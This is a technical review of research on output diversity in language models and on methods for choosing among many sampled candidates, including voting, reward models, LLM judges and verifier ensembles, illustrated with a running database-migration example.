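Top-k with k = 5 would be ideal in this example, but only because the five useful tokens rank above all the others and the user knows there are five. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and found that both conditions often fail in real distributions.

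They call the ranking problem a failure of *order calibration*. To measure it, they stopped a model partway through an answer, added each possible next token in turn, let the model finish by greedy decoding, and had a judge model rate the result. On a story prompt, Qwen3.5-35B mixed valid and invalid tokens far down its ranking, so a tight cutoff lost many valid continuations and a loose one let in many invalid ones. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better, but when 80% of the kept tokens had to be valid, only a small share of the valid continuations survived at every model size.

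The other problem is *shape calibration*. Models put too much probability on a few valid tokens and spread the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid ones. Asking for a random US state isolates this problem. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used a special cutoff rule based on the number of valid next tokens, without information about which ones were valid. The model could then name every state equally often and never gave an invalid answer. It had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary cutoff rules failed because they put the boundary in the wrong place. On random digits, even the special rule didn't easily produce high diversity.

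Banayeeanzade and colleagues estimated how much the ranking problem reduces variety by restricting the first two tokens of an answer to ones the judge had found valid, then sampling normally. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 with no filter, each tuned for at least 80% validity. The results varied widely around those averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

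### How small losses compound

A plan contains hundreds of tokens, and small losses at each one multiply. Suppose that m positions in a text have more than one valid next token, that the valid tokens rank first, and that probability falls by a constant ratio from each rank to the next. To keep invalid tokens very rare, that ratio must be very small, so the top token gets almost all the probability. At a position with two valid tokens, the effective number of choices is then about one, which is half of what was available. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that under these conditions

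$$\text{diversity}\le e^{-m\,c(\varepsilon)},\qquad c(\varepsilon)\to\ln 2\ \text{ as }\ \varepsilon\to 0$$

ε is the largest acceptable share of invalid outputs. Diversity is the effective number of valid outputs, calculated with the entropy formula, divided by the total number of valid outputs. If almost no outputs are invalid, ten such positions limit diversity to at most about 0.001. In tests on sequences of two, three and four random digits, the longer sequences did have a worse trade-off between validity and diversity. A companion proof covers every rule that keeps only top-ranked tokens, if valid and invalid tokens are mixed at many positions.

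These results count distinct texts rather than distinct strategies. An engineer could lose almost all the valid wordings of a migration plan and still have every strategy to choose from. If one or two early tokens decide the strategy, far fewer strategies may be lost than the formula implies. The proofs explain why temperature can't restore an even spread over valid outputs, but they don't show how many different plans it can recover.

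In experiments on finished answers, the effect of raising the temperature depended on the task. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*. On a chemistry task, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut both models' quality scores by more than 40% and also reduced the number of clearly different molecules. On the Game of 24, the same change raised the share of solution types that gpt-oss-120b found from 62% to 67% but lowered its accuracy from 93% to 90%.

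### Is a missing option out of reach, or only rarely chosen?

If a strategy never appears in 100 plans, the model may be unable to produce it, or may produce it only rarely. A different prompt could help only in the second case. Hou and Tang (2026) separated the two cases in *Many Solutions, One Answer* by using problems for which a program can list every solution.

Their symbolic puzzles assign five entities to five different values, and facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leave two, four or six solutions. Their other puzzles are logic grids about who lives in which house. They took these from the ZebraLogic benchmark and removed clues until two to four solutions remained. They sent each of 72 symbolic and 48 grid puzzles to six open models 32 times, with a note that any valid solution was acceptable.

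All six models had strong defaults. If 32 answers were picked at random from a puzzle's six solutions, with each equally likely, the most common solution would make up about 26% of them. The models' defaults were 28 to 47 percentage points more common than expected by chance. The models also tended to have the same defaults. Any two of them agreed on 63–91% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen at random.

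The *cueing test* then adds just enough information to make one chosen solution the only valid one. For example, one symbolic puzzle has two solutions, with E1 in V1 or in V3. Adding "E1 is in V3" leaves only the second, and the model must still work out the other four values. On six-solution puzzles, the three models that Hou and Tang studied most closely gave some solutions in only 4–10% of ordinary requests, but 95–100% of the time when cued. On the grid puzzles, all six models produced cued alternatives about as reliably as cued defaults, with differences of less than four points.

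The models could therefore find these solutions. A cue may make the problem easier, particularly when it has six solutions, because half of those targets needed more than one added fact. Hou and Tang address this objection by also recovering the rare solutions without adding facts.

### Predicting the default

The models behaved as if they were searching in a fixed order and stopping at the first complete solution. Suppose three jobs, A, B and C, need different days. A and C can go on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, but B can go only on Monday or Tuesday. A search that fills the jobs by name puts A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. A search that starts with the job that has the fewest options puts B on Monday, A on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. Both schedules are valid, but each search returns only one, and the order determines which.

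Hou and Tang developed the "fewest options first" rule using earlier answers, then recorded its predictions for 48 new symbolic puzzles before sampling any answers to them. They showed each puzzle in four versions. Where "fewest options first" and name order predicted different solutions, the models' answers matched "fewest options first" more often, by 26 to 45 points. This held for all six models, including two added after they had settled on the explanation.

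Reversing the order in which a puzzle listed its values also raised the share of answers matching the new prediction, by 42 to 49 points in the three main models. On the symbolic puzzles, telling the models which order to search in moved their answers 39 to 91 points towards the solution that order reaches first.

The rule leaves a lot unexplained. On puzzles where the rule and name order gave different answers, it matched only 42–48% of the three main models' answers, though name order matched just 11–16%. In a mixture of eight search orders and random choice fitted to the answers, the search orders accounted for 52–80% of the total weight. Matching the models' answers is also only weak evidence about how the models computed them.

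### Shuffling the order

If the default is the first solution an ordered search reaches, changing the order from one request to the next should produce different solutions. Hou and Tang tried this in two ways. In one, they relabelled the values and listed the facts in a random order. In the other, they left the puzzle unchanged and added an instruction to search in an order they had drawn at random.

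They measured *breadth*, the effective number of solutions (the inverse of the sum of squared shares) as a percentage of all solutions. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Change to the request | Symbolic puzzles | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled presentation | +28 to +43 | +13 to +31 |
| Random search order | +26 to +49 | +11 to +44 |
| "Choose one of them uniformly at random" | −3 to +2 | +1 to +5 |
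| Temperature raised by 0.25 | +2 to +7 | up to +9 |

On six-solution puzzles, shuffling raised Qwen3-1.7B's effective number of solutions from about 2.5 to 4.6, while validity fell from 98.4% to 97.0%. Across both kinds of puzzle, breadth increased in 21 of the 22 tests of the two order changes, and any loss of validity in those 21 stayed within the limits set for the tests.

Asking for a random choice did little because it doesn't change the order of the search. When the temperature was raised by 0.5 instead of 0.25, two of the models gave almost no valid symbolic answers. Qwen3-1.7B kept giving valid ones, possibly because its sampling settings exclude the least likely tokens.

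Hou and Tang then used calendar scheduling, trip planning and graph colouring problems from public benchmarks, each with two to six valid answers. In the next table, a change "passes" if breadth rises and the evidence rules out a drop in validity of more than five points.

| Task | Shuffled presentation | Random order of options to try |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | +9 to +32, passes in 4 of 6 models | not tested |
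| Trip planning | +12 to +16, passes in 3 of 3 | +5 to +9, passes in 2 of 3 |
| Calendar scheduling | −5 to +2, passes in none | +14 to +53, passes in 2 of 6 |

Shuffling didn't broaden the answers on calendar tasks, where five of the six models tended to choose the earliest time that suited everyone, because rearranging the participants and their appointments doesn't change which time is earliest. Giving the models a random order in which to try the times did broaden their answers, but four of the models then proposed too many invalid times. On trip tasks, the models' default answers came partly from the order of the text. The benchmark lists each pair of connected cities in the order they appear in its reference itinerary, and keeping that order raised the share of answers that matched the reference by 10 to 12 percentage points.

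Shuffling therefore seems to help when the default depends on the order of the text, though Hou and Tang did not test that explanation directly. Cueing also worked less consistently on these tasks. On calendars, only three of the six models passed the test for producing cued alternatives nearly as reliably as cued defaults.

For the migration request, shuffling the listed requirements is easy and worth trying a few times. It probably won't change the plans much if the live copy is common in them because so many guides recommend it. In that case, the engineer would have to change what the model considers before it writes a plan.

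### Writing the idea before the answer

PlanSearch does this for programming problems. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, designed it after noticing that repeated samples tended to be small variations on one program. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model for observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. Form every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give eleven combinations.
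3. For each combination, ask the model to derive new observations, and combine those in the same way.
4. For each resulting set, ask for a solution in ordinary language. Then ask the model to suppose that this solution is wrong, criticise it and write another.
5. Turn each solution into pseudocode and then into a program.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs. Some of the observations are wrong, but they still push the model towards approaches it would otherwise rarely use.

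An experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows why the idea matters so much. Wang and colleagues had it write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. With a given sketch, the programs tended to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Coverage with different success rates $p_i$ is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

Ten draws that each have a 10% chance of success give 65% coverage. Ten different ideas, one of which works 80% of the time and nine of which never work, give 80% coverage, even though their average success rate is only 8%. A method can therefore produce worse candidates on average and still be more likely to produce at least one that works.

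PlanSearch often had that effect. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coverage after 200 attempts from 55.6% to 77.0% but lowered the success rate of a single attempt. GPT-4o's coverage rose from 60.6% to 73.0%. A much simpler method, in which one request produces an idea and a separate request turns it into code, reached 70.2% with Claude and 70.4% with GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore came from writing the idea down first, and the rest came from PlanSearch's elaborate combinations.

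Those models are now old. The one model in the study that had learned to reason at length, o1-mini, improved only from 90.8% to 91.3%, though it had little room to improve. Current models also reason before they answer, so the original gains may not carry over to them. PlanSearch needs more computation per program, and it needs a reliable test suite to identify the correct programs. It reached 77.1% after 20 submissions when it filtered programs with the few public tests that came with each problem.

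### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling puts several candidates in one response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who made the typicality-bias argument above, proposed it as a way to avoid mode collapse without training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program then draws one of the answers according to the stated probabilities. A model tends to return the most typical joke when asked for only one, but has to include alternatives when asked for a distribution.

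Independent tests are less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. On the symbolic puzzles, Hou and Tang found that shuffling the presentation increased breadth by 23 to 24 points more than Verbalized Sampling did. On the grid puzzles, shuffling was clearly better for two of the four models, and there was no reliable difference for the other two. The grid comparison is less certain because their program misread Verbalized Sampling's answers more often.

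*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With lists of 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage on the paper's measure was 92.8% for the plain prompt and 87.2% for the version with probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. This suggests that the list helps more than the stated probabilities do. An engineer who wants to see the options may as well keep the whole list instead of drawing one plan from it.

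### Asking for something unlike the earlier answers

A conversation can have the same effect as a list if the user asks for another solution after each answer. Hou and Tang asked four of their models for "a different solution" to the same puzzle. In two turns, the models found 56–75% of the solutions on average, more than they found in two separate requests, even with shuffling.

The same idea helped much less with stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, 2026) collected short human stories written for 44 prompts on a Reddit forum and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. They repeatedly took one story as a reference and asked which of two others had the more similar plot. When a person had written the reference, another person's story was chosen in only 31% of the comparisons that included one. When a model had written the reference,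 another story by the same model was chosen in 80–90% of such comparisons for most of the larger models.

Thennal D K and Hatzel had the models in a group take turns writing stories. They gave each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and told it to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones. Changing top-p had no consistent effect. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made stories more varied for an Olmo model with only supervised fine-tuning, but had little effect after preference tuning.

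Their scoring may have missed some of the improvement. A small preference model chose the more similar story, and it agreed with people only 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The measure is also relative, so if all the models' stories moved apart by similar amounts, the choice of which was closer to the reference might hardly change. Their results are good evidence that the prompt didn't produce human variety, but weaker evidence that it added nothing.

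### Steering a search by its likely answers

Prompting for variety relies on the model to judge what counts as different. Fang and colleagues instead measure the difference while the model is still working. They found that embeddings of complete solutions to the same Game of 24 problem had an average similarity of 0.95, because the solutions shared so much wording. The model's internal state while it wrote the final answer separated different kinds of solution much better. Their method, called answer probing, uses that state to guide a tree search:

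1. Start 16 partial solutions and extend each in several ways.
2. After each extension, add a phrase such as "The final answer is" and let the model complete it. Record the model's internal state during this probed answer, and its perplexity, which is low when the model is confident.
3. Choose 16 partial solutions to continue. Pick them one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

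$$V_i=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{\text{perplexity}_i}-\alpha\max_{j\in S}\cos(H_i,H_j)$$

4. Repeat until the solutions are complete.

H is the average internal state, S is the set already chosen, and α sets the weight on variety. A partial solution scores well if its probed answer looks confident and unlike the ones already in the set.

On the Game of 24, the search raised the share of solution types found in 16 answers from 62% to 69% for both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, while accuracy fell by one to two points. It also found more varied molecules and software tests. But on the Game of 24, gpt-oss-120b reached 67% without the search when sampled at a temperature of 1.5, with almost the same accuracy. The search also uses computation on branches it later drops, and it needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial services rarely provide. A ten-page plan has no short final answer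 to probe, although a one-sentence summary of its strategy might work instead.

### Mixing models and roles

A team can also draw candidates from several models, or give one model several roles. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that pooling answers from two models covered more correct solutions than either model did alone, because the models had collapsed onto different answers. How often models differ in this way depends on the task. The six models in Hou and Tang's study usually had the same defaults. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) found that when sixteen models from ten families interpreted clinical material, their variety was equivalent to that of fewer than two independent contributors, though at least 0.25 contributors more than a single model provided.

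Results on creative work are more positive. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), giving one model different personas increased diversity, and adding four other models increased it further. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a group of different models produced more varied ideas on 20 topics than any of the single-model groups. Some of the paper's other comparisons used only five topics.

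More variety doesn't always improve results. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports no noticeable benefit from new random seeds or mixed models in tests on code, hiring and scientific peer review. For example, agents still missed similar security flaws. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) reports that choosing models for the variety of their correct answers rarely improved on the base model, and that highly varied answers can make the right one harder to identify.

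In *EULER* (2026), a single agent resolved an average of 9.6 mathematical problems, one model in several roles resolved 11.1, and different models in those roles resolved 12.8, all at equal cost. The roles were proposing, criticising and verifying, so part of the gain probably came from catching errors rather than from a wider range of ideas.

The most pessimistic results come from models that talk to one another. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model converse for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic or task. The vocabulary kept growing, but the content soon stopped moving further from its starting point. They tried 13 kinds of intervention, including higher temperature, different prompts and personas, mixed model families, larger groups and random disturbances, but none reliably restored variety. Reinforcement learning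 for diversity did make separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

These conversations are weak evidence against drawing best-of-n candidates from several models, because those candidates never see one another. Kong and colleagues suspect that the models' own earlier text makes their later text resemble it, and a single model that kept continuing its own output showed a similar slowdown. Late in the conversations, a classifier could still tell which model had written a passage, so the models had not converged on the same content. Most tests also had only three conversations per condition, so they could have missed a modest improvement. It is safer to have each model write its plan separately and compare the plans afterwards, because discussion may remove the differences that the extra models were meant to provide.

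### Can collapse be repaired without retraining?

Jiang and colleagues, who proposed the "Artificial Hivemind", called for training methods that preserve diversity without any effort from the user. Schaeffer and colleagues reject a stronger claim that some readers could infer from this. The claim is that nothing done at inference, when the model answers, can help, and they reject it because the evidence for it was the failure of one sampling method. Karouzos and colleagues traced the collapse to the model's weights, but the same weights produce a different distribution of answers for every prompt, so their finding is compatible with recovering diversity by changing the prompt.

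The two sides have mostly tested different things. The evidence against repair comes from changes to token sampling, long conversations without a task, and short stories. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' proof applies to rules that keep top-ranked tokens. They suggest that future decoders use other signals of validity. The evidence for repair comes mainly from logic puzzles, graph colouring, trip planning, contest programming and arithmetic puzzles. A program can check the answers to all of these, and the number of solutions is often small.

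There is strong evidence that missing solutions can be recovered on problems whose answers can be checked. Hou and Tang recovered them by cueing, changing the order and asking for another solution, with very little loss of validity on the puzzles. However, their models still didn't produce the solutions equally often, and no single change worked on every task. Their problems had only two to six solutions, so the results don't show what would happen with hundreds. On Python problems with that many solutions, as described earlier, 512 draws from a leading model produced at most four different results.

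For stories, nobody has shown that prompting can match the variety of a group of people. Migration plans fall between these cases because an expert can check their technical requirements, but nobody has a complete list of the valid strategies. The cueing test still works, but only for strategies the engineer can name. If the model reliably returns a sound customer-by-customer plan when asked for one, it was able to produce that strategy but rarely chose it without the cue.

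### Applying this to the migration

The engineer could look for unnamed strategies with a shortened version of PlanSearch. All the numbers here are invented. The model first gives four observations:

- The largest customers may not all accept a pause at the same time.
- Most records go unread for months.
- The team can change the application's code.
- A short pause at night may be acceptable.

There are eleven combinations of at most two observations. For each one, the engineer asks the model for a plan, then asks it to suppose that plan won't work and write an alternative, which produces 22 plans in total. The model can't verify some of the observations, so the engineer must check them and discard any plan that depends on a false one.

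An ordinary batch of 22 plans would contain about 18 that use a live copy and, on average, 3.2 different strategies. Suppose the new batch has two invalid plans and 20 valid ones, of which seven use a live copy, five use double writing, four move customer by customer, three move records on first use, and one uses backup and catch-up. The effective number of strategies, which is the inverse of the sum of the squared shares, is then 4.0, compared with 1.5 for the original prompt.

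That would be a large improvement for 22 plans, though it would add two invalid plans and require one extra request for the observations. The engineer should still sort the plans blind, since a plan that opens with an unusual observation can turn out to be another live copy. Each strategy's share of the new batch also depends on which observations were combined in the prompts, so the engineer can't assume the most common strategy is the one the model rates most highly.

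## Choosing among the candidates

The engineer in the running example now has 20 valid migration plans that use five strategies, but the company can carry out only one plan. Selectors often miss good candidates in the pool. Researchers call the difference between a pool's coverage and the selector's success rate the *generation-verification gap*. How much of the gap a selector can close depends mostly on the evidence it uses.

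| Selector | What it needs | What it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or a proof checker | Candidates that a program can run or check | Writing the tests and running every candidate | Accepts errors the tests don't cover |
| Majority vote | Answers that a program can match | Almost nothing beyond the draws | Returns the most common answer, right or wrong |
| Weighted vote | Matching answers and a score for each candidate | One scoring pass per candidate | A common error wins unless its scores are much lower |
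| Reward model for whole answers | Training data similar to the task | One scoring pass per candidate | Ranks poorly on unfamiliar tasks |
| Reward model for steps | Labels for individual steps | A score for every step | Rejects candidates that recovered from a mistake |
| Pairwise or list-wise judge | A capable language model and clear criteria | Many comparisons or one very long prompt | Ties, order effects, errors it shares with the generator |
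| Trained generative selector | Training problems with known answers | One long piece of reasoning per pool | Does less well outside its training domain |

### Running the candidates

If a program can run or check the candidates, it is usually best to start with that check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so it can pick one valid proof out of thousands of candidates, but it can't check an argument in ordinary language. Test suites apply to more tasks but are less reliable. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) points out that a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, and a sound one can fail because of its output format or a runtime problem.

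Coding agents often work on changes that have no tests yet, so developers combine tests with a language model's judgement. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTSIFT*, describe a common procedure for choosing among 16 attempts:

1. A trained verifier reads every attempt and keeps the better half.
2. The existing tests show whether an attempt broke something that used to work.
3. A language model writes new tests, and the program runs them too.
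4. The verifier's scores decide among the attempts that remain.

For the open coding agent DeepSWE-Preview, checking the candidates used about 1,050,000 tokens per task, more than the 850,000 it took to generate all 16 attempts. Han and colleagues replaced the first step of checking with a filter that uses the internal states the model had already computed during its attempts. This cut the tokens spent on checking by 62%, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same (60.1%, compared with 59.3%). The filter needs access to the model's internals and a store of earlier runs with known results, so it isn't an option for someone using a commercial model.

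### Why voting stalls while coverage rises

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of draws and one particular wrong answer in 40%. The remaining 30% are scattered over many other wrong answers. Ten draws contain the right answer 97% of the time, since $1-0.7^{10}=0.97$. A vote, with ties settled at random, does much worse:

| Draws | Right answer is in the pool | Vote returns the right answer |
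|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

The vote becomes slightly more accurate at first because the scattered answers rarely get more than one vote each, so one of the two leading answers usually wins. But the wrong answer has a ten-point lead, and with more draws the correct answer is less likely to win by chance.

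As the number of draws grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model. The vote's accuracy over many problems therefore approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the *modal ceiling* and measured it on released logs. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage after 10,000 draws per problem, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%. The vote reached 97% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

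The gap was much larger in the logs described earlier, in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered each MATH problem 256 times. A single answer was right about 27% of the time and the vote was right 45% of the time, but 88% of the problems had at least one right answer in the pool. The vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 draws. Current models would score far higher on these problems, but the ceiling on voting applies to any model because it follows from the law of large numbers.

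A right answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it appears more often than any other answer. The small model solved only 20% of the MATH problems in more than half of its samples. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with its errors spread over different answers.

A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the candidates that give the same answer. With many draws, the winner is the answer with the highest product of share and average score. Suppose the right answer has 30% of the draws and an average score of 0.7, while a common wrong answer has 40% and an average of 0.5. The products are 0.21 and 0.20, so the right answer narrowly wins. With these shares, it wins only if its average score is more than a third higher than the wrong answer's.

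Voting works poorly for choosing among plans. Correct maths solutions tend to agree, but there is no similar reason to expect the best plan to be the most common one. Even if someone first sorts the plans into strategies so that they can be matched, the vote picks the model's default. With the original migration prompt, a vote among 11 draws would return a live copy about 99% of the time. Moving customer by customer, which has a 2% share, would almost never win, even if it were the better strategy for this company.

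Scoring the plans doesn't fully remove the default strategy's advantage. If the scores were pure noise, the top-scoring plan would still be a live copy 80% of the time, because 80% of the plans are live copies. The engineer can reduce this advantage by comparing the same number of plans from each strategy.

### Scoring whole answers or single steps

A reward model that scores whole answers takes little compute to run and can be used even when no two candidates match. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether it suits the task. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) drew 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question in four sets covering maths, science and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time. Choosing with the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models,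 raised this to 72.7%, while a majority vote reached 72.2%. Success rates among the 33 reward models and judges they collected differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a good score on a general leaderboard is weak evidence that a model will work on a particular task.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the program then has to combine the scores. Multiplying them penalises long solutions, because twenty steps that are each 98% likely to be right give a product of only 67%. Taking the lowest score avoids this but ignores how many other steps were doubtful. Labelling each step to train the model is also expensive, so many developers label every step with the final result, which marks the good steps of a failed attempt as bad.

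Even perfect step labels don't determine whether a candidate succeeds. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on software, computer use and biology tasks, in which people had marked the first mistake. In 14% of the runs, the agent made a mistake but still solved the task. In another 23%, it failed without any single decisive mistake. A selector that rejects every run with a bad step would discard the successful runs in the first group and might accept the failed runs in the second.

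### Asking a language model to compare

A language model can judge candidates without further training. The usual method is to ask it for a score, but whole-number scores often produce ties. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a standard judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If the judge puts 60% on a score of 5 and 40% on a score of 4, the candidate gets 4.6 instead of 5.

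In one case, an agent had to rewrite a slow database query without changing its results. One of two attempts checked its output against the original query and succeeded, while the other skipped this check and failed. In 100 comparisons, a standard judge rated the successful attempt higher 12 times and gave the two equal scores 88 times. With fractional scores on a 20-point scale, the judge rated the successful attempt higher 77 times and the failed one higher 23 times. Breaking the standard judge's ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the fractional scores contained extra information.

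Judges may also favour whichever candidate comes first or second in the prompt. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each appears once in each position. The leaders of this round then face all the others. With N candidates and k leaders, the number of comparisons is

$$N+k(N-k)+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 190. Even 74 comparisons involve a lot of text, because the standard setup scores each pair eight times on each of three criteria, and every prompt contains two complete attempts.

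An untrained judge can be badly biased. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model whether coding runs had succeeded, and it recognised only 51 of 14,704 failures. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 57% to 66%, the same as accepting every run would have achieved. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 78%, though the model still missed about a third of the failures. Larger models have biases too. On software tasks, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it rejected were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failed runs.

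A bias that raises or lowers every candidate's score equally does not harm selection, because only the ranking matters. Selection is difficult when a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and accepts nearly everything, because nearly all the candidates are then tied.

### Training a model to select

A generative selector reads the whole list of candidates, reasons about them and picks the best one. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this with reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems. Each training list had at least one correct candidate, but no more than half were correct, so the model couldn't do well by guessing or by following the majority. The table shows the results when the untrained version of the same model wrote eight candidates per problem. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

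| Selector | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Majority vote | 52.6% | 25.0% | – |
| Same small model, prompted to select | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Small model trained on maths selection | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, prompted to select | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect choice | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

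The small model selected hardly better than chance without training, but training brought it close to a model almost five times its size on maths. Voting gave no improvement on HMMT, while the trained model found many of the correct answers that weren't the most common. It also worked on candidates from larger models, though it had seen none of these in training. The competitions have only about 30 problems each, so its lead over voting on AIME is too small to be good evidence that it is better.

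Training helped less on code. A version trained on programming problems reached only 36.8% on LiveCodeBench. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this result partly to unreliable tests and partly to how much a reader must check in a program. Long candidates are also a problem for any selector that reads the full list. The training lists were limited to 16,000 tokens, and a single agent run can exceed that.

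### Combining weak verifiers

Combining several verifiers may work when no single one is good enough, but averaging their scores is risky. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, averaging ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1% accuracy, less than the best-ranked one alone. On hard science questions and on maths, averaging was worse than taking the first answer.

Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to accurate verifiers. It converts each score to a yes or no, drops verifiers that carry little information, and multiplies the evidence from the rest:

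$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\prod_i\frac{P(\text{vote}_i\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{vote}_i\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, its acceptance triples the odds that an answer is right. Acceptance raises the odds by only a fifth if the verifier accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

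These acceptance rates would normally require a large set of labelled answers. Weaver estimates them from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers err independently, the chance that both accept an answer is

$$P(\text{both accept})=\pi a_1a_2+(1-\pi)b_1b_2$$

where π is the share of right answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the rates at which the verifiers accept right answers, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the rates at which they accept wrong ones. Every pair of verifiers supplies another equation, so with enough of them a program can solve for the unknown rates. Only π comes from labels, for about 1% of the questions.

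Weaver chose the right answer 87.7% of the time, while perfect selection would have scored 91.9%. This is a large improvement, but running more than 30 models on every answer takes a lot of computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the models' combined score. The smaller model kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computation for checking by more than 99.9%. One variant of Weaver groups questions by the observed ratio of right to wrong answers, which a user without an answer key wouldn't know.

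The calculation also assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. If all of them accept a wrong answer for the same reason, the formula counts one mistake many times and gives that answer a very high probability of being correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers helped less as more of them shared biases on hard questions.

### Errors that the judge shares with the generator

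The same problem can affect a single judge. If a model picks the wrong file because it misreads the request, a judge that misreads the request in the same way will approve the choice. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It measured how much models' mistakes overlap, correcting for chance because two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated.

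Panels of judge models help less than their size implies because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which the errors of nine different judge models had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to only about two independent votes. Approval from several judges is therefore weak evidence that a plan is sound.

Checking the facts is a better defence than adding opinions. *VeriHarness*, a system that Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, developed at Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Cambridge, uses one model as both generator and judge but gives the judge access to the task's files and tools. It works in three steps:

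1. One copy of the model lists the points on which the attempts disagree and looks for evidence to settle each one.
2. A second copy looks for errors in what all the attempts have in common, including requirements that all of them missed.
3. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the attempt with the fewest serious defects, and can then correct it.

In the researchers' example, three attempts report a company's revenue. Two give 100 million from a draft report, one gives 120 million from the final version, and all three give the currency as dollars when it should be euros. A majority vote would return 100 million. Checking which version of the report each attempt used would lead to 120 million, but the currency would be wrong whichever attempt was chosen.

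Shared errors were common in real attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each task in APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting assignments. When all ten agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. The second copy never rejected a correct value that all ten attempts agreed on, but it left some shared errors in place. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct earlier result and missed the error in a later step.

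### Choosing an agent's plan before it acts

A selector can choose the agent's plan, each of its actions, or one of several finished attempts. Choosing the plan takes the least compute, because each candidate is a page or two of text instead of hundreds of steps. It could also prevent a lot of wasted work. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the first mistake in 46% of the failed runs was in reasoning or planning. In the PlanSearch experiments described earlier, programs written from the same solution sketch tended to be either nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.

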